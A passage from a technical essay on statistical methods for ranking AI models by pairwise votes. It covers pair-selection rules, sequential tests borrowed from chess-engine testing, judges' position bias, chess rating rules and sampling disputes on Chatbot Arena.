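$$2^{-n_{ij}-m_{ik}-m_{jk}} \;\times\; \epsilon_{ij} \;\times\; 2^{-N_i-N_j}$$

The first part keeps coverage even by falling with *n*, the number of comparisons between the two models, and *m*, the number of times each model has already appeared on that prompt. The middle part, ε, is the standard error of the pair's win rate, so pairs with uncertain win rates get more weight. The last part falls with *N*, each model's total number of comparisons, and so favours new models. The program then judges the combination with the highest weight.

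The powers of 2 make this close to a strict rotation. Each extra comparison halves a model's weight in the last part, and a pair needs twice the standard error to offset this. How close the models are in rating has almost no influence on which pair is chosen.

Yuan and colleagues tested UniCBE on AlpacaEval with 15 models at a time and averaged the results over 10,000 runs. With GPT-4o as the judge, UniCBE needed about 17% fewer comparisons than random sampling to estimate win rates with an average error near one percentage point. Chatbot Arena's rule needed fewer than random sampling but more than UniCBE. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, UniCBE still beat random sampling, but Chatbot Arena's rule did not. AlpacaEval's fixed anchor did far worse than the other three methods. When they removed the parts of UniCBE one by one, accuracy fell most without the part that covers pairs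 and prompts evenly.

The two tests measure different things, so this result need not contradict the case for close opponents. Yuan and colleagues treated the judge's verdicts on every pair and every prompt, a finite list of 84,525 comparisons, as the truth. Covering a finite list evenly is an efficient way to sample it. On a public site each voter brings a new prompt, so the evaluator cannot balance prompts and would lose part of the 17%.

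The saving was much larger when new models joined. Yuan and colleagues started with 11 models and added another after every 2,000 comparisons, and UniCBE then saved more than half the comparison budget. After the first 2,000 comparisons, each of the 11 models has taken part in about 364. A method that always picks the model with the fewest comparisons includes the new model in nearly all of the next 400, which is enough for it to catch up. Random sampling includes it in only one comparison in six. The fixed anchor also did well in this test, despite its poor results elsewhere, because every new comparison included the new model, so most of the saving probably comes from simply giving new models priority.

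### How Arena picks pairs in 2026

Around its second anniversary in 2025, Arena, then called LMArena, said it used a simple rule, showing the best and newest models more often. Visitors wanted to use the best models, and extra votes helped stabilize the ratings of new ones.

Arena's policy, last updated on April 30 (Arena, 2026), is closer to plain random sampling. Each public model typically has the same chance of appearing. Every battle must include at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles must be between two public models. Up to 80% can therefore include an unreleased model that a developer is testing.

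Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated version of the policy, lets Arena adjust these selection chances "for leaderboard integrity and overall user experience". It adds that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased whatever the chances are.

Arena does not present this as a judgment on its 2024 rule. But collecting 5% fewer ratings is a small gain for a site with tens of millions of votes, and a uniform draw is easier to explain to developers who suspect that their rivals get better treatment.

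### Elo with random opponents

Lanctot and colleagues made the broadest recent comparison of methods for ranking AI systems as data come in. The systems they rank are game-playing programs, called agents. In each round, a method picks a task and two agents, then updates its ranking using the agents' scores on that task. The study covers 17 methods, 12 of which pick the two agents uniformly at random.

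The error measure for the top three of eight agents gives five-sevenths of the weight to the share of the true top three that the method misses, and two-sevenths to pairs of agents in the wrong order. The measure for the full ranking counts only pairs in the wrong order. Lanctot and colleagues average the error over 10,000 rounds, so a method does well only if it finds a good ranking early.

The first test used synthetic data with eight agents and 50 tasks. Each task had its own ranking of the agents, a random variation on the true one, and the scores were noisy. The second test used published results of eight agents on 57 Atari games. The program drew random scores based on each agent's average and spread on each game. Since nobody knows the true order of these agents, the reference was the ranking that disagreed least with the rankings on the individual games.

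| Method | How it picks agents | Synthetic, similar tasks (top 3) | Synthetic, varied tasks (top 3) | Atari (top 3) | Atari (all 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | At random | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.242 | 0.260 |
| Upper confidence bound | Favours high or uncertain averages | 0.003 | 0.046 | 0.242 | 0.074 |
| Proportional representation | At random, but selects tasks | 0.009 | 0.037 | 0.045 | 0.014 |
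| Elo, fitted to all results | At random | 0.009 | 0.050 | 0.033 | 0.011 |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | At random | 0.012 | 0.063 | 0.019 | 0.008 |
| Maximal lotteries | Favours likely winners | 0.019 | 0.079 | 0.043 | 0.022 |

The Elo method in this table is a joint Bradley–Terry fit. It converts each pair of scores into a win or a loss and ignores the margin. It was never the best, but it did well on every test, and Lanctot and colleagues call it consistently reliable. On the Atari games, its full ranking put an average of about a third of a pair in the wrong order, out of 28 pairs. Soft Condorcet Optimization, a ranking method from voting theory, did better on Atari and slightly worse on the synthetic data. The game-by-game Elo update had an Atari error of 0.037 for the top three, so it was only slightly less accurate than the joint fit.

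Ranking agents by average score worked very well on the synthetic data but was the worst method on Atari, where it put about seven of the 28 pairs in the wrong order. A few games with large score differences can dominate an average, whereas an Elo fit counts every win equally. The upper-confidence-bound method, which gives more trials to agents with high or uncertain average scores, had the same weakness. Nash averaging treats evaluation as a contest between agents and an opponent who picks the hardest tasks. It did badly on both kinds of data because it concentrated on unrepresentative tasks.

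The study does not show that adaptive pairing is useless, because the methods that chose agents adaptively also ranked them differently, and the two effects cannot be separated. None of the methods combined an Elo fit with pairs chosen for their uncertainty, and Lanctot and colleagues list uncertainty sampling among the ideas to try next. Adaptive pairing also had little room to reduce the number of comparisons needed, since eight agents form only 28 pairs and 10,000 random rounds compare each pair about 357 times. The study does support using a joint fit with random pairs as the baseline that any more sophisticated method should have to beat.

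### Keeping some pairs random

An evaluator who adopts a more sophisticated pairing rule should still draw some pairs at random. Placement and rating limits depend on early estimates, and a vote between models with distant ratings can reveal that an estimate is badly wrong. Distant pairs also test whether rating gaps add up, which votes between closely rated models cannot do on their own. Lanctot and colleagues include a similar safeguard in their proportional-representation method, which works from a reduced set of tasks but draws from the full set 5% of the time.

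Reweighting also works only if every pair has some chance of being selected. The evaluator should store the pair's selection probability with each vote, because it changes as the ratings change and is hard to reconstruct later. Standard UniCBE always picks the combination with the highest weight, so it has no such probabilities to store.

### Adding one model to a board of 32

Suppose a leaderboard has 32 models rated 20 points apart, from 1000 to 1620. A developer submits a new model, and the evaluator can collect 1,000 votes on it. For comparison, Arena added nine models in November 2023 and collected more than 25,000 votes on them, or about 2,800 each.

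The evaluator begins with three placement rounds of 20 votes and refits the new model's rating after each round, as in SWIM:

| Round | Opponent | Votes won by the new model | Fitted rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16th, rated 1320 | 14 of 20 | 1467 |
| 2 | 9th, rated 1460 | 9 of 20 | 1445 |
| 3 | 10th, rated 1440 | 11 of 20 | 1455 |

More placement rounds would be pointless because the evaluator already knows which opponents are within about 100 points of the new model, and any of those is nearly as informative as an exact equal. The new model's rating has a standard error of 46 points, and the weaker of two models 20 points apart comes out ahead in 31% of 20-vote matches. If the only question were whether the new model is the best on the board, testing could probably end here, because the leader is 165 points ahead. If the developer wants the win rate against one particular rival, the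 remaining votes should go to that pair.

To place a new model in the full ranking, the evaluator uses 750 votes to compare it with the 15 models rated within 150 points of it, 50 votes for each. The remaining 190 votes compare it with opponents drawn at random from the whole leaderboard, about six for each model. The evaluator should mix these with the 750 so that a bad placement shows up early. If the new model's rating changes, the evaluator should update the set of nearby opponents to match.

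If the existing ratings are exact, the new model's rating ends with a standard error of 11.6 points. Here is how other ways of spending the 1,000 votes compare:

| Schedule | Votes on the new model | Standard error of its rating |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs among all 33 models | about 61 | 52 |
| New model against random opponents | 1,000 | 12.9 |
| Placement, 750 close opponents, 190 random ones | 1,000 | 11.6 |
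| Placement, then close opponents only | 1,000 | 11.3 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from putting the new model into every comparison. Choosing close opponents lowers the error by only another 1.3 points, although random opponents would need about 240 more votes to match that. The random share adds 0.3 points of error, a small increase given the checks it allows.

The existing ratings also contain errors. If each has an independent standard error of 10 points, the errors largely cancel across many opponents, and the new model's standard error rises only from 11.6 points to about 12. If the evaluator had spent all 1,000 votes on one equally strong opponent, that opponent's error would have raised the total from 11 points to about 15. With the mixed schedule, the 95% range is about 23 points either way, which puts the new model in 9th, 10th or 11th place.

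## Testing whether one model beats another, and when to stop

Developers often need to know only whether a new version is better than the old one, rather than where it ranks. Programmers of chess engines (programs that play chess) ask this about almost every change they make. Their methods suit AI evaluation better than those of human tournaments because chess engines, like AI models, are programs. The best-documented example is Fishtest, the system that tests changes to Stockfish, a free engine much stronger than any human. Fishtest uses volunteers' computers to play the changed version against the current one.

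### Playing each opening twice

Fishtest starts its games from an opening book, a file of positions that arise after the first few moves. Many of these positions favour one side, so the engines play each one twice, swapping colours. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains that Fishtest then scores the two games as a unit. A win earns 1 point and a draw ½, so the new version scores 0, ½, 1, 1½ or 2 points per pair.

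Suppose an opening is so good for White that White wins both games. Counted separately, the games are a win and a loss, which looks like noise. Counted as a pair, they are worth exactly 1 point, the score expected of equal engines. One change from February 2026, recorded in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260228-1058* (2026), produced these pairs in its first test:

| Points for the new version | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1½ | 2 |
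|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of games | 317 | 10,389 | 22,942 | 10,757 | 331 |

The variance of these pair scores is 0.133. Two unrelated games with the same shares of wins, draws and losses would have a combined variance of 0.258, so pairing roughly halves the number of games the test needs. The saving was much smaller when Fishtest used more even openings. In *Fixed nodes games and the pentanomial model*, Michel (2019) measured a variance reduction of about 15%.

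Balanced openings also waste games. Strong engines almost always draw from them, and a draw does little to show which engine is stronger. In August 2021 Fishtest switched to openings that clearly favour one side. In *New unbalanced openings are used in the SF-Framework*, Pohl (2021) expected this to cut draws from around 90% to around 50%. In the February 2026 test, 48% of the games were draws. If an opening is too lopsided, however, the favoured side wins both games of a pair, so each engine wins once and the pair is tied. TCEC, a championship for chess engines, therefore chooses openings for some of its leagues to limit both draws and pairs in which the same colour wins twice.

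### The sequential probability ratio test

Fishtest uses a sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), so it does not fix the number of games in advance. Abraham Wald developed the method in the 1940s for quality control in factories. The same test could be applied to votes between two AI models.

The evaluator first picks two hypotheses. Under *H*₀ the models are equal, and under *H*₁ the new one is 10 Elo points ahead and wins 51.44% of decisive votes. The evaluator also picks two error rates: α, the chance of accepting *H*₁ when *H*₀ is true, and β, the chance of accepting *H*₀ when *H*₁ is true. After every vote, the program updates the log-likelihood ratio,

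$$\text{LLR} = \sum_{\text{votes}} \log\frac{P(\text{vote} \mid H_1)}{P(\text{vote} \mid H_0)}$$

A win for the new model adds log(0.5144/0.5), or 0.0284, and a loss subtracts 0.0292. The test goes on until the total crosses one of two bounds:

$$\text{accept } H_1 \text{ above } \log\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}, \qquad \text{accept } H_0 \text{ below } \log\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

With both error rates at 5%, the bounds are log 19 and −log 19, or ±2.94, the figures that appear in every Fishtest record. After 5,000 votes, the new model needs a lead of about 175 votes to pass. After 10,000, it needs about 246, and it fails if its lead is only 40, because a lead that small is much more likely if the models are equal than if the new one is 10 points better.

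If either hypothesis is exactly true, the sequential test takes about 6,400 votes on average. A test with a fixed number of votes and the same error rates needs about 13,000. The sequential test is slowest when the true value is halfway between the hypotheses, and even then it averages about 10,500 votes, though a single run can take far longer.

Fishtest states its hypotheses in "normalized Elo", which divides an engine's advantage by the game-to-game noise. According to *Fishtest Mathematics*, the expected length of a test then depends only on the bounds, whatever the share of draws. Let *t* be the average score above one half, divided by the standard deviation per game as estimated from the pairs. For *N* games,

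$$\text{LLR} \approx N\,(t_1 - t_0)\left(\hat t - \frac{t_0 + t_1}{2}\right)$$

Fishtest tested the February change using two hypotheses, 0 and 2 normalized Elo, which correspond to *t* values of 0 and 0.00576. The change scored 50.22% over 89,472 games, which gives a *t* of 0.00859. The formula then gives 89,472 × 0.00576 × (0.00859 − 0.00288) = 2.94, and the test stopped there. Fishtest had detected an advantage of about 1.5 ordinary Elo points.

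A change that passes a test at ten seconds a game, plus a small increment per move, must pass another at sixty seconds. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251101-1002* (2025) records a change that passed the short test and failed the long one. The second stage also filters out most lucky passes. A worthless change has a 5% chance of passing the first stage and at most a 5% chance of passing the second, so at most one in 400 passes both. Retries make a lucky pass more likely, and Stockfish's *Fishtest faq* suggests trying no more than four or five versions of an idea. If five worthless versions each took a single-stage test, there would be a 23% chance that at least one passed.

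Code simplifications have an easier test to pass, with hypotheses of −1.75 and 0.25, because simpler code is worth having even if it adds no strength. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260208-1422* (2026) records a simplification that passed after 517,472 games with 304 more losses than wins. A company that wants to replace a model with a cheaper one could use the same test design, since it only needs to know that the cheaper model is not noticeably worse.

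The test decides between two hypotheses and is a poor way to measure the gap. According to the FAQ, the estimated gains of successful changes are too high on average, because a lucky streak helps a change pass. An evaluator who wants to publish a win rate should measure it on votes collected after the test ends.

### From openings to prompts

| Fishtest | Comparison of two AI models with an LLM judge |
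|---|---|
| Opening | Prompt |
| Colours reversed in the second game | Answers swapped for the second judgment |
| Advantage of one colour | Judge's preference for one position |
| Balanced opening that ends in draws | Prompt on which both answers are equally good or bad |
| Pair score from 0 to 2 | Points from both judgments, with ½ for a tie |

Reversing colours in chess cancels any advantage the opening gives one side, but swapping the order of two models' answers cancels only the judge's preference for a position. If a prompt asks for computer code, the model that codes better has the advantage in both orders. The evaluator therefore has to choose prompts that resemble the intended use, because swapping can't correct for a poor choice of prompts.

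A second judgment also differs from a second chess game because it concerns the same two answers and mostly repeats the first. Suppose two models are equally good and the judge's verdict flips on a quarter of prompts when the answers change places. Judging 1,000 prompts in both orders takes 2,000 judgments and measures the win rate with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. Using those 2,000 judgments on 2,000 different prompts, with the answers in random order, reduces the error to 1.1 points. Swapping is as efficient only if half of the verdicts flip. It makes sense when prompts are scarce or when generating answers costs more than judging them. On a fixed benchmark it is usually worth doing, since judging 1,000 prompts only once each would give a standard error of 1.6 points.

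Dropping prompts that never separate the models reduces the number of judgments needed, just as unbalanced openings reduce the number of games, but it also enlarges the measured gap between the models. A contributor to the forum thread *Testing depend largely on good Openings* guesses that a 4-point gap between engines might become 40 points or more with unbalanced openings. Testers can use selected prompts to establish which model is better at hard tasks, but not to estimate the win rate that ordinary users would see.

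### How answer order sways LLM judges

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 LLM judges on MT-Bench, a set of answer pairs that experts had already compared. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, so a judge with no position bias would choose the first answer half the time.

| Judge | Distance from 50% |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4 points |
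| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.1 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5 points |
| Qwen 3 8B | 19.2 points |

If one model's answers always came first, a bias of 8.3 points would distort the comparison by about 58 Elo points, which is more than most gaps on a leaderboard. Repeating the question with the answers in the same order does not reveal this bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts each time under those conditions, yet were among the most biased.

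An evaluator cannot measure a judge's position bias once and subtract it afterwards, because the bias varies with the material. Claude Haiku 4.5 was fairly neutral on MT-Bench. But in a swap test on summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), it favoured the second position in 794 of its 908 order-dependent results and the first in one. GPT-4o-mini also leaned heavily towards the second position on the summaries, but in a much smaller test in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the answer shown first won its majority vote on 21 of 29 questions.

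*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the order in which a judge sees two answers matters most when they are close in quality, which is also when an evaluator most needs a reliable verdict. Recording a tie when the two orders produce different verdicts loses little information. One of those verdicts must favour the worse answer, so the judge is right exactly half the time on such pairs. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) found that four judges' first verdicts matched the correct answer on 47–51% of pairs that flipped and 60–69% of those that did not. It also predicted flips from the judge's internal activations during a single reading. An evaluator might eventually use such predictions to request a second judgment only for pairs that are likely to flip.

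### How many votes a small gap needs

Suppose an evaluator fixes the number of votes in advance and uses a one-sided test with the standards that Don-Yehiya and colleagues applied to prompts, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. If the better model wins a share *p* of decisive votes, the number required is about

$$n = \frac{0.25\,(1.645 + 0.842)^2}{(p - 0.5)^2}$$

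where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. The last two columns of this table show the average length of a sequential test with the same error rates:

| Gap in Elo points | Better model wins | Fixed number of votes | Sequential, if the gap is real | Sequential, if the models are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50.6% | 47,000 | 29,000 | 20,000 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 7,500 | 4,600 | 3,200 |
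| 20 | 52.9% | 1,900 | 1,200 | 800 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 300 | 190 | 130 |

Halving the gap between two models quadruples the number of votes needed to detect it. A benchmark with 750 prompts, the size of Arena-Hard-v2.0, can reliably detect a gap of about 32 points if there are no ties.

The top scores on Arena's text leaderboard were much closer than that in mid-November 2026. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology site, lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 1526 ± 10 after 4,273 votes and Gemini 4 Argon at 1522 ± 5 after 20,779. If the two errors are independent, Carbon could plausibly be from 7 points behind to 15 points ahead. The site rightly treats the two as tied.

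Determining which model ranks higher would take about 47,000 decisive votes if Arena paired the two only with each other. If it paired them only with other models, each would need about 93,000, because indirect comparison takes four times as many votes in total. Claude Opus 4.6, the most heavily tested model in the summary, had 84,375. Collecting this many votes is probably not worthwhile, because a 4-point lead means that users prefer the better model 506 times in 1,000. A company choosing between the two would learn more from comparing price or speed.

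### Why repeated checks mislead

These fixed sample sizes are valid only if the evaluator tests once, after the last vote. But people often look at the results as they arrive and are tempted to stop when the difference becomes significant. Each look is another chance for random variation to produce a significant result. With a two-sided 5% test and five evenly spaced looks, two equal models have a 14% chance of appearing different at least once. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally accurate models and examined them 200 times. Standard rank intervals with a nominal error rate of 5% made at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of runs, depending on the method.

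The SPRT lets testers check the result after every vote because its bounds already account for repeated checks, but a result counts only if it crosses a bound. Stockfish's *Creating my first test* therefore tells programmers never to stop a standard test by hand unless they find a critical bug early on.

An anytime-valid method is more flexible. Its error guarantee covers all looks together, so the evaluator can stop for any reason, including an empty budget. Khosravi and Huo explain their version through a gambler who bets on one model. The gambler starts with 1 unit and stakes a fixed fraction λ of the current capital on each result. For votes at even odds, the capital after *w* wins and *l* losses is

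$$(1+\lambda)^w (1-\lambda)^l$$

If the models are equal, the game is fair, and the gambler's expected capital stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%. An evaluator who declares a winner only when the capital reaches 20 therefore has a false positive rate of at most 5%, however often they check the results.

This method is closely related to the SPRT. If λ is 0.0288, the capital is exactly the likelihood ratio from the 10-point example, though the SPRT stops when that ratio reaches 19 and the gambler stops when it reaches 20. But a stake that suits a 10-point gap is too small for a 100-point gap, so Khosravi and Huo average the capital of five gamblers with stakes from 3% to 50%. An evaluator can also run such a bet against every possible value of the gap and keep the values it has not rejected. These values form an anytime-valid interval,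 which has at least a 95% chance of containing the true gap at every look.

An anytime-valid confidence interval allows evaluators to stop early, but it is wider than an ordinary interval at any given point. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), anytime-valid tests left five of nine neighbouring pairs on a leaderboard unresolved, only one more than tests run only once.

Testing a whole leaderboard takes more votes, because each look brings many chances of error. Khosravi and Huo's method covers models scored on the same benchmark questions, not pairwise votes. For votes, they point to a method by Gu and colleagues that divides the 5% among all ordered pairs of models. Twenty models have 380 ordered pairs, so each gambler's capital would have to reach 7,600 instead of 20. Capital grows exponentially when one model really is better, so reaching 7,600 takes roughly three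 times as many votes as reaching 20.

### Ties and repeat voters

The sample sizes above count only decisive votes. If 30% of votes are ties, the 47,000 decisive votes for a 4-point gap require 67,000 votes in total. Counting each tie as half a win for both sides leaves the required total about the same, because it shrinks the measured advantage along with the noise.

How ties are counted changes the reported gap. Stockfish's general FAQ gives the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. If draws count as half points, the winner scores 58.5%, a lead of about 60 Elo points. Without the draws, it wins 90% of the games, a lead of about 390. Both calculations give strong evidence that the same engine is better, but the leads differ so much that the evaluator should choose one rule beforehand and publish the share of ties next to the rating.

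Several votes from one person also carry less information than the same number from different people, because personal taste affects them all. If each person casts *m* votes on the same two models, and two votes by the same person have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of votes is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

In Cohere's evaluation, about 65 annotators voted on 800 samples, or roughly 12 votes each. If votes by the same person have a correlation of 0.05, those 800 votes are worth about 510 independent ones. At the same correlation, a thousand votes from 20 people would be worth only 290. The average is lower on a public site, where Chiang and colleagues counted 243,329 votes from 90,051 users, or 2.7 each. A low average can still include a few people who vote hundreds of times, and they reduce the effective sample the most.

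Repeated judgments by an LLM judge have the same problem. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that judges changed some of their verdicts between runs even with the randomness setting at zero. Ten runs can average out that instability, but they still reflect one judge's view of one pair of answers. An evaluator who counts them as ten votes will stop the test too early.

A sequential test can handle both kinds of repetition if it bets on groups of votes. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests how well AI models read price charts, scores ties as one half and places one bet on the average of each group of related trials. In a comparison of two chatbots, a group would be all of one person's votes, or all of one judge's verdicts on a prompt.

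## Ratings that depend on who was compared with whom

More votes make a rating more precise, but they do not correct errors caused by the choice of opponents. Chess is a well-documented example, because strong players can choose many of the events they enter and so have some control over whom they play.

### The 400-point rule

FIDE updates ratings with the Elo formula, using *K* = 10 for leading players. Until October 2025, FIDE treated any rating gap above 400 points as exactly 400. On FIDE's scale, the stronger player's expected score at that gap is 92%. A win therefore earned a leading player at least 10 × 0.08 = 0.8 points, however weak the opponent was.

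In September 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, then second in the world, won all 11 of his games at the Louisiana and Iowa state championships. None of his opponents was rated above 2250, according to *October 2025 FIDE Ratings* (2025), yet he gained nine rating points. *FIDE Scraps 400-Point Rule For 2650+ Players, 'Triggered By Nakamura'* (2025) explains that he played these events because he needed 40 rated games to qualify by rating for the Candidates Tournament, whose winner plays for the world title.

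The Elo update normally limits such gains. As a player's rating rises, so does the expected score, and the gains shrink until the rating matches the results. The cap removed this brake, because the expected score could never exceed 92%. The average change per game is

$$K \times (\text{average actual score} - \text{counted expected score})$$

Friedel (2025), in *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule*, cites figures from the chess statistician Jeff Sonas showing that, over 15 months, players rated 2600 to 2799 scored 96.5% in 199 games against opponents rated below 2000. Under the cap, a player with that record gained an average of 10 × (0.965 − 0.92) = 0.45 rating points per game, and would have kept gaining as long as the games continued.

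FIDE changed the rule from 1 October 2025. For players rated 2650 and above, about 70 people, the full rating gap now counts in every game. When the gap exceeds 735 points, their expected score is 100%, so a win earns them no rating points. The cap still applies to everyone else.

The new rule errs in the other direction. A player who scores 96.5% when the table expects 100% loses 0.35 rating points per game. In Sonas's example, a grandmaster who scores 12.5 out of 13 against very weak opponents gains five rating points under the old rule and loses five under the new one. Sonas says the new rule starts at a rating of 2651, but FIDE's wording includes 2650. *Keymer Storms To No. 4, Gukesh Back in Top 10* (2025) reports that Nakamura won an event in Canada with 5.5 out of 6 and lost 3.4 rating points under the new rule.

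The former Polish champion Bartłomiej Macieja objected that the Elo formula underestimates the weaker player when the rating gap is very large. TarjeiJS writes in *FIDE Faces Backlash After Rule Changes, Accused Of 'Stealing' Rating Points* that FIDE ran no simulations before the change, and that this was the rule's fourth wording in four years. Sonas's 199 games support Macieja's objection. A cap at 500 points, where the expected score is 96%, would have fitted those games better than either version of the rule.

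FIDE's *Change in Rapid & Blitz Rating Regulations* (2024) takes a blunter approach to faster games by not rating any game between players 600 or more points apart if either is above 2600. An AI evaluator could easily adopt a similar rule for votes between models with very different ratings. These votes carry little information, and their effect on the ratings depends on the formula being accurate for very large gaps.

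### Pools that seldom meet, and drift

Professional esports teams play most of their matches in regional leagues and meet teams from other regions at a few international events. If both teams have the same *K*, an Elo update adds to the winner's rating what it subtracts from the loser's, so a region's total rating changes only when its teams play teams from other regions.

Suppose two regions have 1,000 players each, both with an average rating of 1500, but the second is really 200 points stronger. For the ratings to reflect this gap, 100,000 points have to move from the first region to the second. With *K* at 32, a game between players from different regions who are both rated 1500 moves 32 × (0.76 − 0.5) = 8.3 points on average, and later games move less as the rating gap opens. The correction therefore takes more than 12,000 games between the regions. A joint fit needs far fewer because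 it can shift a whole region's ratings at once. A hundred games between the regions would measure the gap with a standard error of about 41 points, provided that the ratings within each region are accurate.

Ratings can also drift over time within a single pool. When newcomers enter with ratings that are too low and then improve, they take points from established players who still play as well as before. In March 2024 FIDE tried to reverse this deflation with a one-off correction, so a rating of 1500 did not mean the same in April as it had in February. *FIDE adds rating points to more than 300 000 players* puts the correction at up to 400 points for about 350,000 people rated below 2000. FIDE also raised the ratings of weak newcomers by adding two imaginary draws against 1800-rated opponents to their first results, as ChessBase India's *The new FIDE Rating and Title Regulations* describes.

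AI leaderboards have a related problem, because a Bradley–Terry fit determines only the gaps between models' scores. If a model's score falls by 20 points between two editions of a leaderboard, the first thing to check is whether the scores of models ranked near it fell too.

### How a schedule can reverse two models

A joint fit has no cap on rating gaps, but it can go wrong in the same way if the Bradley–Terry formula mispredicts some pairs. Take four models with these true win rates:

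| | Against B | Against C | Against D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52% | 70% | 90% |
| B | – | 70% | 90% |
| C | – | – | 60% |

A is slightly better than B, and there is no cycle, but the win rates do not fit the formula. C's and D's results against A imply that C is about 235 points ahead of D, while C's 60% win rate against D implies a lead of only 70.

If the evaluator compares only A with D, B with C, and C with D, the fit puts A 382 points above D, B 147 above C, and C 70 above D. A therefore leads B by 164 points, allowing for rounding. If the evaluator replaces the first two pairings with A against C and B against D, B leads A by 164 points. Collecting more votes on the same pairings will not correct either result.

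### Unequal sampling on Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million comparisons on Chatbot Arena, involving 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the site. They found that the site showed some developers' models far more often than others'. Individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons. The highest daily share for a single model was 22.0% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta, and 3.3% for the start-up Reka.

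These daily maximums are probably too high. They come from about 5,800 battles that the team collected between January and March 2025, or roughly 65 a day if spread evenly, and the highest of many noisy daily figures tends to overstate the true rate. The shares of all battles are more reliable. OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, received a combined 29.7%.

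If the Bradley–Terry formula holds, unequal sampling makes ratings less precise for models that appear less often, but it does not by itself favour those that appear most. A model with a tenth as many votes as another has a standard error about three times as large, so its rank varies more.

The extra battles also give developers more prompts to train on. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on three data mixes and tested each version against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a benchmark built from Arena prompts. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons, and the version trained on 70% Arena data won 49.9%. The score on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 66.5% to 65.9%, so the gain was specific to Arena-style prompts.

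In its reply, Arena defended showing the best models more often, whoever made them. It also objected that Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge and 500 fixed prompts, so the training result may not carry over to human votes. The two sides disagreed about how much of the site goes to open models. Arena put the share at 40.9% and accused its critics of reporting 8.8%. Most of that difference comes from how "open" is defined, since the paper's figures for fully open-source and open-weight models add up to 38.6%.

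### Private variants

Before releasing a model, a developer can test several anonymous variants on the site and publish only the best. Singh and colleagues traced 27 such variants to Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 to Google. They identified the developers mainly by asking the models who had made them, so some attributions may be wrong.

Even identical variants get different scores. The team submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Arena correctly replied that the confidence intervals overlap, and a 17-point difference is normal chance variation when each score has a margin of error of about 20 points. But a developer who sees both scores can choose to publish only the higher one.

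The size of this advantage is in dispute. Singh and colleagues estimated it with a simulation. Their paper's summary of findings reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, while the main text reports about 50 points from 20. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, the Arena team objects that the simulation draws scores from a bell curve whose width Singh and colleagues chose, and that this width determines the size of the gain. Arena's own simulation gives a gain of 11 points after 50 tests of 3,000 votes each.

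A rough calculation supports Arena's figure for luck alone. With 3,000 votes against equal opponents, a rating has a standard error of 6.3 points. The highest of 50 such ratings is on average about 14 points too high, or 2.25 standard errors. Another 3,000 votes after release would halve that overestimate. A gain of 50 points or more therefore requires variants that really differ. Arena thinks helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose. Singh and colleagues worry that developers are instead finding the variant that best suits Arena's voters.

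Meta's case supports that worry. The developer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) quotes a statement in which Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 model listed was a version customised for human preference. Arena then added the publicly released version as a separate entry.

Since September 2025, if Arena first tested a model anonymously, it has marked the model's score "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after release. A developer that wants a score before releasing a model must now confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. But Arena has not adopted the paper's main recommendation, a ban on withholding scores. Its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test several variants, see the results privately, and withdraw a variant during testing.

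### Retired models

Arena also retires models, which then get no new votes. Singh and colleagues counted 205 models whose sampling rate had fallen to nearly zero, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. The retirement rate was 80% for proprietary models and 88% for open-weight ones.

Old votes stay in the data used to fit the ratings. This does no harm if people keep asking the same kinds of questions, but on Chatbot Arena the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. In May 2026, Arena also began to count votes from ordinary chats that it converts into battles. These tend to involve longer and harder prompts. Arena had collected such votes only since March, so models retired before then have none.

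Singh and colleagues simulated how retiring a model affects rankings, using four models and two kinds of task, the second of which gradually replaced the first. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind and 20% on the second. On an even mix, B would win 55% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 35 Elo points. If D retires while the first kind still dominates, B's record against it stays near 90%, which corresponds to a lead of 382 points. In the simulation, retiring D after half of the 2,000 battles moved A and D down the ranking and B and C up. The team chose win rates that make the effect easy to see, so the simulation shows that retirement can reorder a leaderboard, but not how often it has done so.

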